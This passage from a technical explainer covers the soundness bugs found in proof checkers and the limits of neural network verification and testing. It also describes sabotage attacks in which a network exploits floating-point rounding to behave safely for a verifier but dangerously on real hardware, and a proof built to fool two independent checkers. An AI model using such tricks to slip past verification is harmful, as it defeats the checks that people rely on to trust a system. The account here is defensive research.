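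While testing the system, Philipp found soundness faults in three existing certificate checkers and five solvers. One checker, drat-trim, interpreted numbers that begin with a zero in base 8. It therefore accepted a proof that a certain formula had no solution, although it had one. A solver called Sundance produced a valid proof for the wrong problem, because it ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. (Verifiers for neural networks have had soundness faults too, as the next section describes.)

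Two checkers are much better than one only if they rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a test program. They suggest this is because compilers differ greatly in their internal design. Philipp's checkers are less independent than those compilers. Almost all of his agents used the same language model, and the agents that wrote the faster checker had read the definitions behind the other one. Philipp accepts that shared errors remain possible, especially in specifications and in the code that reads input files.

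Using independent checkers also gives less protection against an attacker, who can put one trick for each checker into the same proof, as Kumar did with Lean and Nanoda. But the attack works only if both checkers have unrepaired faults at the same time, so anyone who had already installed the latest version of Nanoda should have been able to reject the Collatz disproof.

### Why nobody can count the remaining faults

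The table groups the findings by where the bugs were. It omits the faults in Rocq and a few CompCert crashes whose cause Yang and colleagues do not give.

| Search | Neighbouring code | Specification | Rest of trusted base | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, with Csmith | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Cryspen's libraries | 9 | 4 (one or more in proofs) | – | – |
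| lean-zip | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Lean, July to September 2026 | – | – | 2 | 4 |
| Bounded model checking | – | 35 harnesses | – | – |
| Philipp's tests | – | – | 5 solvers | 3 certificate checkers |

These numbers depend on where people looked and how hard, so they do not show how many faults remain, or even which place has the most. For example, Kolyakov and colleagues set out to study specifications, so they found specification errors.

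A search also reveals only faults that its inputs can trigger. Csmith generated no programs with text strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so six years of processor time provided no evidence about how CompCert handles them. The failure rate also depends on the tester's settings. Yang and colleagues note that they could make a compiler's crash rate as high as they liked by generating more programs that trigger known bugs. After a long campaign, the remaining bugs are mostly ones that the tool triggers rarely or never. In 2019 John Regehr, one of Csmith's developers, ran a million tests on LLVM overnight and found no faults, but this did not mean that LLVM had none left.

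The same caution applies to lean-zip. By the rule of three, 105 million runs without a memory fault in its own code suggest that fewer than one run in 35 million would reveal one. But this estimate holds only for inputs like the ones the fuzzers produced, and an attacker would choose different ones. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, which they are not, because fuzzers usually build new inputs from earlier ones.

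Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. The number of bugs in a program can be estimated in the same way. Suppose one team finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's bugs, so its 15 bugs may be about half of the total, which would then be 30. This assumes every bug is equally easy to find. In reality both teams find the easy ones, so the lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Both will probably miss the very rare faults that Littlewood and Strigini describe.

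New search methods can also suddenly raise the number of known bugs. The run of discoveries in the summer of 2026 came after people started to search more thoroughly, often with AI, and does not mean that Lean had become less reliable. According to Brossard, the fault behind the Collatz disproof affected all earlier versions of Lean 4.

Searches for bugs in proved programs have so far covered programs that someone had a reason to examine, so they don't show how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. To measure that, researchers would have to pick proved programs at random, search them all equally hard and publish the results even when they found nothing.

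They do support a comparison within a single program. Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in both the proved and unproved parts of their three systems, and found them mostly in a few hundred lines at the boundary between the two. They then built automatic tests that skip the proved code and concentrate on this boundary. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but this is a generous measure of how well they work, because the team designed them with those bugs in mind.

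## Attempts to verify neural networks

Most neural networks are hard to verify because verification takes a lot of computation and, for many tasks, there is no specification to check against. Undecidability is not the obstacle, since these networks always halt.

Researchers usually get around the missing specification by proving something simpler. Suppose that the camera network in the tank wall looks at a picture and answers "above the limit". Nobody can define which pictures deserve that answer, but engineers can at least require that it stay the same when every pixel becomes very slightly brighter or darker. This is a robustness property. A network *N* is robust at the input *x* within the distance *δ* if

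*N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*) for every *x*′ with |*x*′<sub>*i*</sub> − *x*<sub>*i*</sub>| ≤ *δ* for all *i*

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the brightness of pixel *i*. For a network that estimates a number, the estimate must stay within a stated range.

In many neural networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the answer. Testing cannot rule this out, because there are too many possible changes to try. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may rise or fall by one brightness step out of 255, there are up to 10<sup>1466</sup> slightly different pictures. A proof can cover all of these pictures without running the network on each one.

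### A network with two units

Networks consist of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A very small network has one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units:

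*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

If *x* is positive, the first term equals *x* and the second is zero. If *x* is negative, the first is zero and the second equals −*x*. The output is therefore the absolute value of *x*, and it never exceeds 1.

Suppose that an engineer wants a tool to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time:

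1. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1.
2. Both ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*) therefore lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The upper bound of 2 is correct but too high for the tool to prove the claim, even though the claim is true. The tool recorded a separate range for each unit, but not the fact that the two units cannot both output 1 at once. The false alarm about the tank's inlet and drain valves had the same cause.

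The tool can still prove the claim by splitting the input by sign. For *x* from 0 to 1, the first unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1. For *x* from −1 to 0, the outputs are swapped, so the sum is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input.

Better tools can avoid this split by using sloping lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, *x* cancels out and the bound is exactly 1. But each line is 0.5 too high at *x* = 0, and in a network with many layers such errors can build up until the tool has to split.

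### Why the cases multiply

A ReLU unit is on if it passes its input through and off if it outputs zero. Once a tool has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can check it quickly. But *n* units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of on and off. A network with 300 units has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, as many as the possible states of the tank controller with 25 stored readings.

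Probably no method can verify every neural network quickly. To verify a network, an engineer describes the forbidden outputs and checks that no input within given limits leads to one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argues that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete. This means that a computer can quickly check evidence that one exists, but a method that always found the answer quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

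Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles ask whether somebody can choose true or false for each letter so that a list of conditions holds, such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate this condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*)))

Each condition's result is 1 if at least one part of the condition is true, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds the results for 50 conditions can output 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly.

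The network also has to exclude inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) showed that the part of the construction meant to do this did not work, and replaced it with ReLU(½ − *x*) + ReLU(*x* − ½) − ½, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. This is the two-unit network from above, shifted sideways and down by a half. The paper also showed that the problem remains NP-complete for networks with just one layer, but becomes manageable if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit.

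NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so experiments are needed to find out how long a tool takes to verify a network trained for a real task.

### Networks that help aircraft avoid collisions

The best-known experiment used prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft computers. They found that 45 small networks, taking up less than 3 megabytes in total, could replace the table.

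Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. The network scores five options, which are carrying on, turning gently left or right, and turning sharply left or right.

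Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex that delays splitting a ReLU unit's on and off states into separate cases. It looks for an input that violates the property, at first allowing some units to have impossible outputs. It then corrects these one at a time, and splits a unit only after correcting it five times. On eight simple test problems, the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three, with a four-hour limit per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each in about a minute and a half or less.

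The researchers then checked ten safety-related properties, some on a single network and some on dozens. Of the 171 combinations of network and property, they proved 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on five. For example, they proved that 42 networks never indicate that the way is clear in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proofs of one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total but needed only 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2<sup>300</sup>.

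All but one of the violations concerned the same property, which requires that the option to carry on never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In 35 networks it sometimes did. Katz and colleagues concluded that this was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. If they were right, the property was too strict. The remaining violation was a real discrepancy between a network and the table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already shown it, and the plan was to retrain the network.

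They also tested robustness around five inputs. Three were robust up to the largest distance tried, 0.1. The other two were robust within 0.025 but not within 0.05, so a result for one input is weak evidence about another.

Each of these properties concerns one piece of advice at one moment. As the aircraft turns, its situation changes, and a different network may take over a few seconds later. Every piece of advice could satisfy its property and the sequence could still lead to a collision, for instance by alternating between left and right. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions.

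### The 2026 competition

Verification tools have become much faster since then. They compete every year in VNN-COMP, where each tool is given a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

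The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time.

The 94 percent is not a forecast for other networks. Almost a third of the problems concern two text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). The results for individual tasks vary more:

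| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated pictures | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95% |
| Small pictures in 10 classes, short time limits | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 84% |
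| Small pictures in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Most units then stay on or stay off for every allowed input, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. A network with a few million parameters can be harder to verify if every pixel may change.

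Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the results are still far from what a safety-critical system needs. One such network correctly classifies 84 percent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes. α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66 percent of the pictures that the answer was right and would stay right if each brightness value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Another network of the same design, which had to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57 percent correctly, and its answers were proven right and robust for 35 percent. A component that misclassifies 43 percent of ordinary pictures is of little use in a car, even if some of its answers are proven robust.

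The competition networks are also much smaller than many in use. One set of problems uses two vision transformers, which classify small pictures and belong to the same family as large language models. Each has at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers made them shallow and narrow because verification was difficult. The competition's object detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, for pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. Many language models in use have billions of parameters. A network with one billion is about seven times as large as VGGNet16, more than 13,000 times as large as either transformer and about 77,000 times as large as an ACAS Xu network.

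### Wrong answers from verifiers

The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards ten for a right one. Even so, eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid violating input. Agate had 955 such results, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and the winning tool had one. Agate's developer blames at least some of Agate's on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out violating inputs.

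The published totals do not separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Recording a real violation incorrectly will not lead anyone to install the network by mistake, but declaring a false property proved might. SobolBox can make the second mistake by design, because it samples the network's outputs and may declare a property true without a proof. Its developer calls these verdicts unsound.

The totals may also be too low. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so if a tool wrongly claims a proof and no other tool finds a violation, the mistake goes unnoticed. Two sets of problems help catch such mistakes. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as in the NP-completeness argument. The other contains violations that its designers hid from the usual search methods.

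Five tools had no recorded mistakes, including Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 problems solved. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its lack of recorded mistakes is encouraging, but this evidence comes from testing. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds, as Philipp does for conventional programs.

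### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property that does not hold for the network as it runs on a computer. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, a computer cannot store 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 and rounds it to 2<sup>24</sup>. It therefore computes (2<sup>24</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>24</sup> as 0, but (2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup>) + 1 as 1, the correct answer to both. Graphics processors carry out many additions in parallel, and their order may change between runs.

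Rounding has also caused problems in VNN-COMP. In earlier years the organisers accepted violations slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting the same property. Since 2026, the violating input has to be exactly within its limits. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but its answer no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

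Rounding can also help an attacker. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) cites two attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors in the solver a verifier relied on. Jia and Rinard's attack worked when the verifier and the installed network used different numerical precision.

Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that detect where they are running. A simplified version needs only one addition to the two-unit network:

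*s* = (2<sup>24</sup> + 1) − 2<sup>24</sup>
*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) + 10 · (1 − *s*)

In exact arithmetic, *s* is 1, so the last term vanishes and the output never exceeds 1, which a verifier can prove. On a single-precision chip that performs the operations in the order shown, *s* is 0 and the output is at least 10. The networks that Szász and colleagues built are similarly sensitive to the precision or the order of operations, and every verifier tested gave wrong results for them.

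The verifier must account for the arithmetic on the installed chip, including every order in which the chip might add numbers, which requires much more computation. Making the verifier's own calculations more exact does not help, because the proof would still be about a network that computes without rounding. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, as a promising alternative because their rounding errors are easier to bound.

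This attack requires sabotage, so it matters most to a company that gets its network from a source it does not trust. In an honestly trained network, nobody has deliberately amplified the rounding errors, and a proof with a wide safety margin will probably still hold despite them. That is not proven, however, so the chip's arithmetic has to be listed in the trusted base.

### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

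Even if these technical problems were solved and a tool could verify any network on any chip, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. For a self-driving car, they would want to prove that whenever a pedestrian is ahead, the network detects one. But as with the tank pictures, nobody has mathematically defined which pixel grids show a pedestrian, who may be in a wheelchair, in a carnival costume or half hidden behind a van. Developers train networks on examples largely because they cannot write such a definition.

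Robustness is a substitute for the wanted property, and a network can be robust without having that property. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is robust, since its answer never changes. Researchers therefore start from pictures that people have labelled and check that the network's answer is both right and robust. This excludes the network that never reports a pedestrian, but the proof covers only the labelled pictures and their close variations. The 10<sup>1466</sup> variations of a small colour picture make up about one in 10<sup>5932</sup> of all possible pictures of that size. The car's next picture of a pedestrian will almost certainly not be among those that anyone has checked.

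If the engineers enlarge the neighbourhoods, the requirement may become wrong. At dusk, a distant person in dark clothes may differ from the road by fewer than 8 brightness steps. A picture of the same road without the person is then within 8 steps of the original, so the robustness property requires the network to report a pedestrian in that picture too.

Some VNN-COMP problems use substitutes closer to what engineers want. One set tests whether a network still recognises an object indoors when the camera moves or turns. This is more realistic than arbitrary noise, but the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

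Another set of problems uses a second network, the generator, to draw road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The property to prove is that the distance estimated by the network being verified stays close to the chosen one. This resembles the specification that the tank camera lacked. Because the generator has only five inputs, the best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems. But the generator is itself a learned component, and a proof covers only the pictures it draws, which may differ from how real vehicles look in real weather.

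Proofs about text classifiers have the same problem. The two text classifiers in the competition decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each question in several ways, converted each version into 30 numbers and drew the smallest box containing the results. A proof covers every point in the box, but some of those points may not correspond to any sentence, and a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

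### Controllers that read numbers

Supporters of verification can reply that many networks do not take images as input. The inputs of an ACAS Xu network are distances, angles and speeds, and people can specify its required behavior in those terms. The same is true of many industrial controllers.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is exploring neural networks for uses that include regulating a cooling tower, aligning parts of the Large Hadron Collider and estimating the parameters of radiation monitors, as Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*. Typical requirements for a controller are that a temperature should settle around 30 °C and must never exceed 60 °C. Temperature is a measured quantity, so these requirements can be specified without defining anything in terms of pixels.

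The cooling tower's network imitates a conventional controller that chooses its actions by optimisation. An earlier CERN team verified several of the network's properties, including whether it can ever command a fan speed within a given range. A verifier looks for violations, so the team gave it the opposite claim, that the speed always lies outside the range. An input that violates this claim shows that the network can command a speed within the range.

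Writing such requirements down still takes work. Fink and colleagues report that safety engineers, control engineers and verification experts use different terms and often misunderstand each other. The safety engineer starts with a risk analysis, the control engineer turns its results into concrete limits, and the verification expert translates those limits into formulas. They often have to repeat these steps several times before the formulas express what all three meant.

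Whether the 60-degree limit holds also depends on the tower. The controller sets a fan speed, the tower's temperature changes, and the controller reacts to the new temperature. To verify this loop, a tool needs a mathematical model of the tower as well as the network. It can compute the range of possible temperatures after one step, then after two, and so on. But each step may widen the range to include temperatures that can't occur, and most methods of this kind cover only a limited number of steps. Fink and colleagues add that the best tools for checking single decisions can handle up to tens of thousands of ReLU units, whereas most methods for loops do not scale to large networks.

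A barrier function can extend the proof to unlimited time. It assigns a number to every state of the plant, for example zero or less to all permitted starting states and a positive number to all unsafe states. If no single step can lead from zero or less to a positive number, the plant never becomes unsafe. This is the same idea as Dijkstra's loop invariant. The tool has to check only one step, but somebody must first find a suitable function, which is still difficult for large networks.

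Tools can already verify a neural network controller together with a model of the system it controls, if that system is small. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 such problems, in which the proposers had combined the controller and the model into a single network. Three tools solved all 12, proving the required property in six and finding violations in the other six. None of the systems had more than six state variables.

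Engineers can also specify some networks that don't control anything directly. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. One property requires the estimate to move in the right direction when certain measurements change, and seven tools solved all 62 problems. Another group supplied networks that choose settings for a power grid. The specification requires power to balance at every junction, as physics dictates, and lines, generators and voltages to stay within the equipment's limits, up to a small tolerance. The group admits that the changes in demand it used for these problems do not exactly match physical laws.

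The reply therefore holds for controllers with a modest number of measured inputs, if engineers can say which outputs are unsafe. To verify a claim about how the plant behaves over time, they also need an accurate model of the plant. A network that adjusts the tank's valve according to a float would qualify, but the camera network in the tank wall would not, because its input is a picture.

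## Tests of learned components

Nobody can write a full specification for the camera network in the tank wall, so its owner has to rely mostly on tests. Engineers developed the usual test methods for programs written line by line, and several work poorly on networks.

### Coverage when the rules are in the weights

Testers of conventional software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a warning, because a line that has never run may contain any mistake, but high coverage is weaker evidence that the program is correct. In the tank program with the wrong number format, tests with readings of 500 and 2,000 run every line and produce the right commands without revealing the bug.

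Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network, because what the network has learned is in its weights rather than its code. The code consists mainly of loops that multiply and add, and nearly any input runs all of them. In the *DeepXplore* (2017) experiments, ten random inputs ran all the code of each of 15 networks.

*DeepXplore* instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The same ten inputs covered at most a third of the units, and no more than 1.5 percent in three networks that classify photographs. The measure depends heavily on the threshold. In an example with six units, four count as covered at a threshold of 0 but only one at 0.75.

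Neuron coverage is useful for finding errors only if tests that cover more units also reveal more errors. Bensalem and colleagues doubt this, because a unit, unlike a variable in a program, has no clear meaning of its own. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested it in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified two algorithms that search for small input changes that make a network err, so that the algorithms also raised neuron coverage. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer a car. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural pictures.

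Other measures did no better. Aviation engineers use a strict form of code coverage that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested a version for neural networks on 200 test sets of 1,000 pictures and found a correlation of −0.54 between coverage and the share of pictures altered to fool the network. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection.

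A newer measure, NLC, uses the spread of the units' outputs and has no threshold. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that its value can fall when testers add tests. If two tests make a unit output 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did. NLC's inventors suggested ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the value depends on the order of the tests, which reduced it by up to 10.42 percent in experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

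*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that, for language models, inputs that cause errors add only 0.32 percent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Coverage reflected how varied a test set was in 26 of 33 configurations. It may therefore help a tester notice that test inputs are too similar, but it is poor evidence that they will reveal errors.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

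Without a useful measure of coverage, developers mostly judge a network by its score on test examples kept out of the training data. Two networks with the same score can still behave very differently in new conditions.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the same pictures. They changed only the seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. They also adapted a larger pretrained network, BiT, to the task 30 times. They tested all the networks on ordinary pictures and on distorted versions of them. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

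| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

The ResNet-50 networks' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A network's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on the distorted ones.

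Misleading training data cannot fully explain this. The National Academies mention a network that told bears from dogs by the snow in the background. If the data had rewarded such a shortcut, all 50 networks should have learned it and failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues argue that the data often permit many solutions that score equally well, and that the seed determines which one the developer gets. They found the same effect in medical networks. Ten versions of a network that detects eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test.

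*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes five controllers that behaved identically in their training environment, where they had to complete five jobs. When the number of jobs rose to between six and ten, the controllers differed in how likely they were to complete them all.

Robustness can also vary between networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. A verifier then tried to prove that each network was robust around 100 pictures. It succeeded for 54 percent of them on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points. The study is small. The verifier also had a limit of five minutes per picture, so some of the variation may reflect how easy a network is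 to verify rather than how robust it is.

Choosing the best of several networks helps only if that network also does better on new inputs. In Le and Cao's experiment it did for digits, but for pictures of frost on Mars, the correlation between the networks' results on two halves of the test set was as low as 0.31.

Test scores can also be too high because the test data resembles the training data too closely. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compared driving networks trained on a data set's original division with networks trained on a division that keeps training and test places separate. For the network DiffusionDrive, the original division gave a driving score 6.0 points higher. The gap was 6.9 points at places where the training data included a drive. Elsewhere it was 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, so much of the apparent skill came from training on the same places.

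### Repairing one error

When testers find a bug in a conventional program, a programmer can often fix it by changing one line. Developers usually repair a network by training it further on examples of the error, which changes weights the network also uses for other inputs.

A simple formula shows the danger. Suppose that a learned component estimates the tank's level as

level = 10 · *a* + *w* · *b*

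where *a* is the height of the waterline in the picture, *b* is the amount of glare and *w* is 0. In a picture with strong glare, *a* is 210 and *b* is 50. The estimate is 2,100, but the true level is 1,800. Training changes *w* to −6, and the estimate becomes correct. In another picture, *a* is 205 and *b* is 20, and the old estimate of 2,050 was right. The new estimate is 1,930, so the controller opens the valve above the limit. The repair has removed a harmless error and created a dangerous one.

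The networks trained by D'Amour and colleagues suggest how many answers retraining can change. Pairs of ResNet-50 networks with almost equal accuracy disagreed on 16 percent of ordinary pictures on average. If one network replaced the other, up to 8 percent of all answers could change from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right, with no change in accuracy. The BiT networks, which all started from the same pretrained network, disagreed on 6.4 percent. A small repair may change fewer answers, because these networks differed in their whole training or adaptation, not in a single correction.

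Developers can rerun all their old tests after each repair, but this reveals only new errors on the old test pictures. The repair itself may also be narrower than it seems. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that training on inputs from one kind of attack did not repair the errors that coverage-guided tests had found. (A later section describes a robotaxi fix that did not hold.)

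### Tests without a right answer

A tester also needs to know the right answer. The specification gives it for the tank program, but for a camera picture somebody has to measure the level or label the picture by hand, which is slow and sometimes wrong.

Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking whether two answers are consistent with each other. For example, the network estimates a level of 2,060 millimetres from a picture of the tank whose true level nobody has measured. The tester then makes every pixel slightly brighter, as if a lamp had been switched on, and runs the network again. This time it estimates 1,940. The level did not change, so the tester can tell without measuring it that at least one estimate is wrong by 60 millimetres or more. The controller would close the valve for one picture and open it for the other.

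Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that apply this idea to driving. DeepTest alters road pictures and checks the steering angle a network predicts, and DeepRoad uses a second network to add rain or snow. *DeepXplore* uses a related method, comparing several networks with each other. By changing only the brightness of 2,000 road pictures, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 inputs that exposed disagreements for each of three driving networks.

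The same method works for text. D'Amour and colleagues used language models to score how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking". The two scores should be equal, but the difference between them tended to follow the share of women in each profession, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seed. On the ordinary test, all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90.

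Metamorphic tests have the same weaknesses as robustness properties. A network that never changes its answer passes the brightness test, and a large enough change to a picture can alter the right answer. Comparing networks does not reveal a mistake they all make.

### A pedestrian behind a van

The National Academies recommend that engineers divide the operating domain (the conditions in which a system is meant to work) into a catalogue of scenarios and measure the error rate in each. Much of this testing takes place in simulation because some situations are too dangerous or too rare to test on a road.

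In one scenario, a car is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead. The car covers some distance while its network recognises the pedestrian, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared and needs another 13.8 metres to stop.

- In daylight, recognition takes half a second. The car travels 6.9 metres in that time and stops after 20.7 metres.
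- At dusk, recognition takes a full second. The car would need 27.7 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 22 kilometres per hour.

A simulator can repeat a test with different speeds, distances and clothing. Trying every combination of ten values for each of six such variables takes a million runs, which a computer can complete without endangering anyone.

If the car hits the pedestrian in 4 percent of the simulated runs, that figure does not measure its failure rate on the road, because the tester chose how many runs took place at dusk. To estimate the real rate, engineers need to know how often each combination of conditions occurs on the road. They also need a simulator that renders dusk accurately enough that the car takes as long to recognize the pedestrian as it would in reality.

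### From the simulator to the hardware

The National Academies count the difference between simulated and real conditions as a form of distribution shift. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robot controllers trained in simulation to insert a peg into a hole. Some learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in the simulator but often failed on a real robot, where the timing was less exact.

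The researchers therefore trained several controllers with different seeds, added random errors to their simulated movements and chose the one that still succeeded most often. They report that this success rate in simulation correlates well with real performance. This makes it useful for choosing between controllers, but the simulated failure rate may still differ from the real one.

Even a simulator that matches the real failure rate can be wrong about which scenarios cause failures. Suppose that engineers run 200 scenarios both in a simulator and on a test track, and the car fails in 20 scenarios each time. If only 12 of those scenarios are the same, the simulator has missed eight real failures and predicted eight that did not happen. Engineers who fixed only the simulated failures would leave 40 percent of the real ones in place. To learn how far they can trust a simulator, they have to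 compare its results with the track results for each scenario.

### The same request twice

A conventional program such as the tank controller gives the same answer whenever it receives the same reading. A language model may give different answers to the same input, because it calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and most services then choose one at random according to these probabilities.

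Always choosing the most probable word removes this source of variation, but rounding can still make answers differ. A service usually processes several customers' requests together, and how many it processes at once can affect the order in which the processor adds numbers. That order changes the rounding, as in the example with 2<sup>24</sup> + 1. When two words are almost equally probable, rounding can decide between them, and every later word depends on that choice. If this happened at one word in 1,000, two 500-word answers would differ 39 percent of the time. Most of these differences would be harmless, unlike a change from OPEN to CLOSE.

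Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence even for that one input. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain request 5 percent of the time, a tester has to send the request 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that answer at least once. Developers can keep the additions in a fixed order, though this usually slows the computation. The answers are then repeatable, but they may still be wrong, and a slightly reworded request is a new input.

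### Language models that move things

Some robot controllers now build on models pretrained on pictures and text. They receive camera pictures and a written instruction and output movements. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, on a cheap robot arm, along with two controllers trained from scratch. All four were trained on 12 to 200 human demonstrations, and each trained version had to perform the task with the object in ten positions.

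Repeating the tests changed the outcome at 40 of 120 positions. If every attempt had been a coin toss, about 60 would have changed. Some of this variation probably came from the test bench rather than the software, because nobody can put an object back in exactly the same place.

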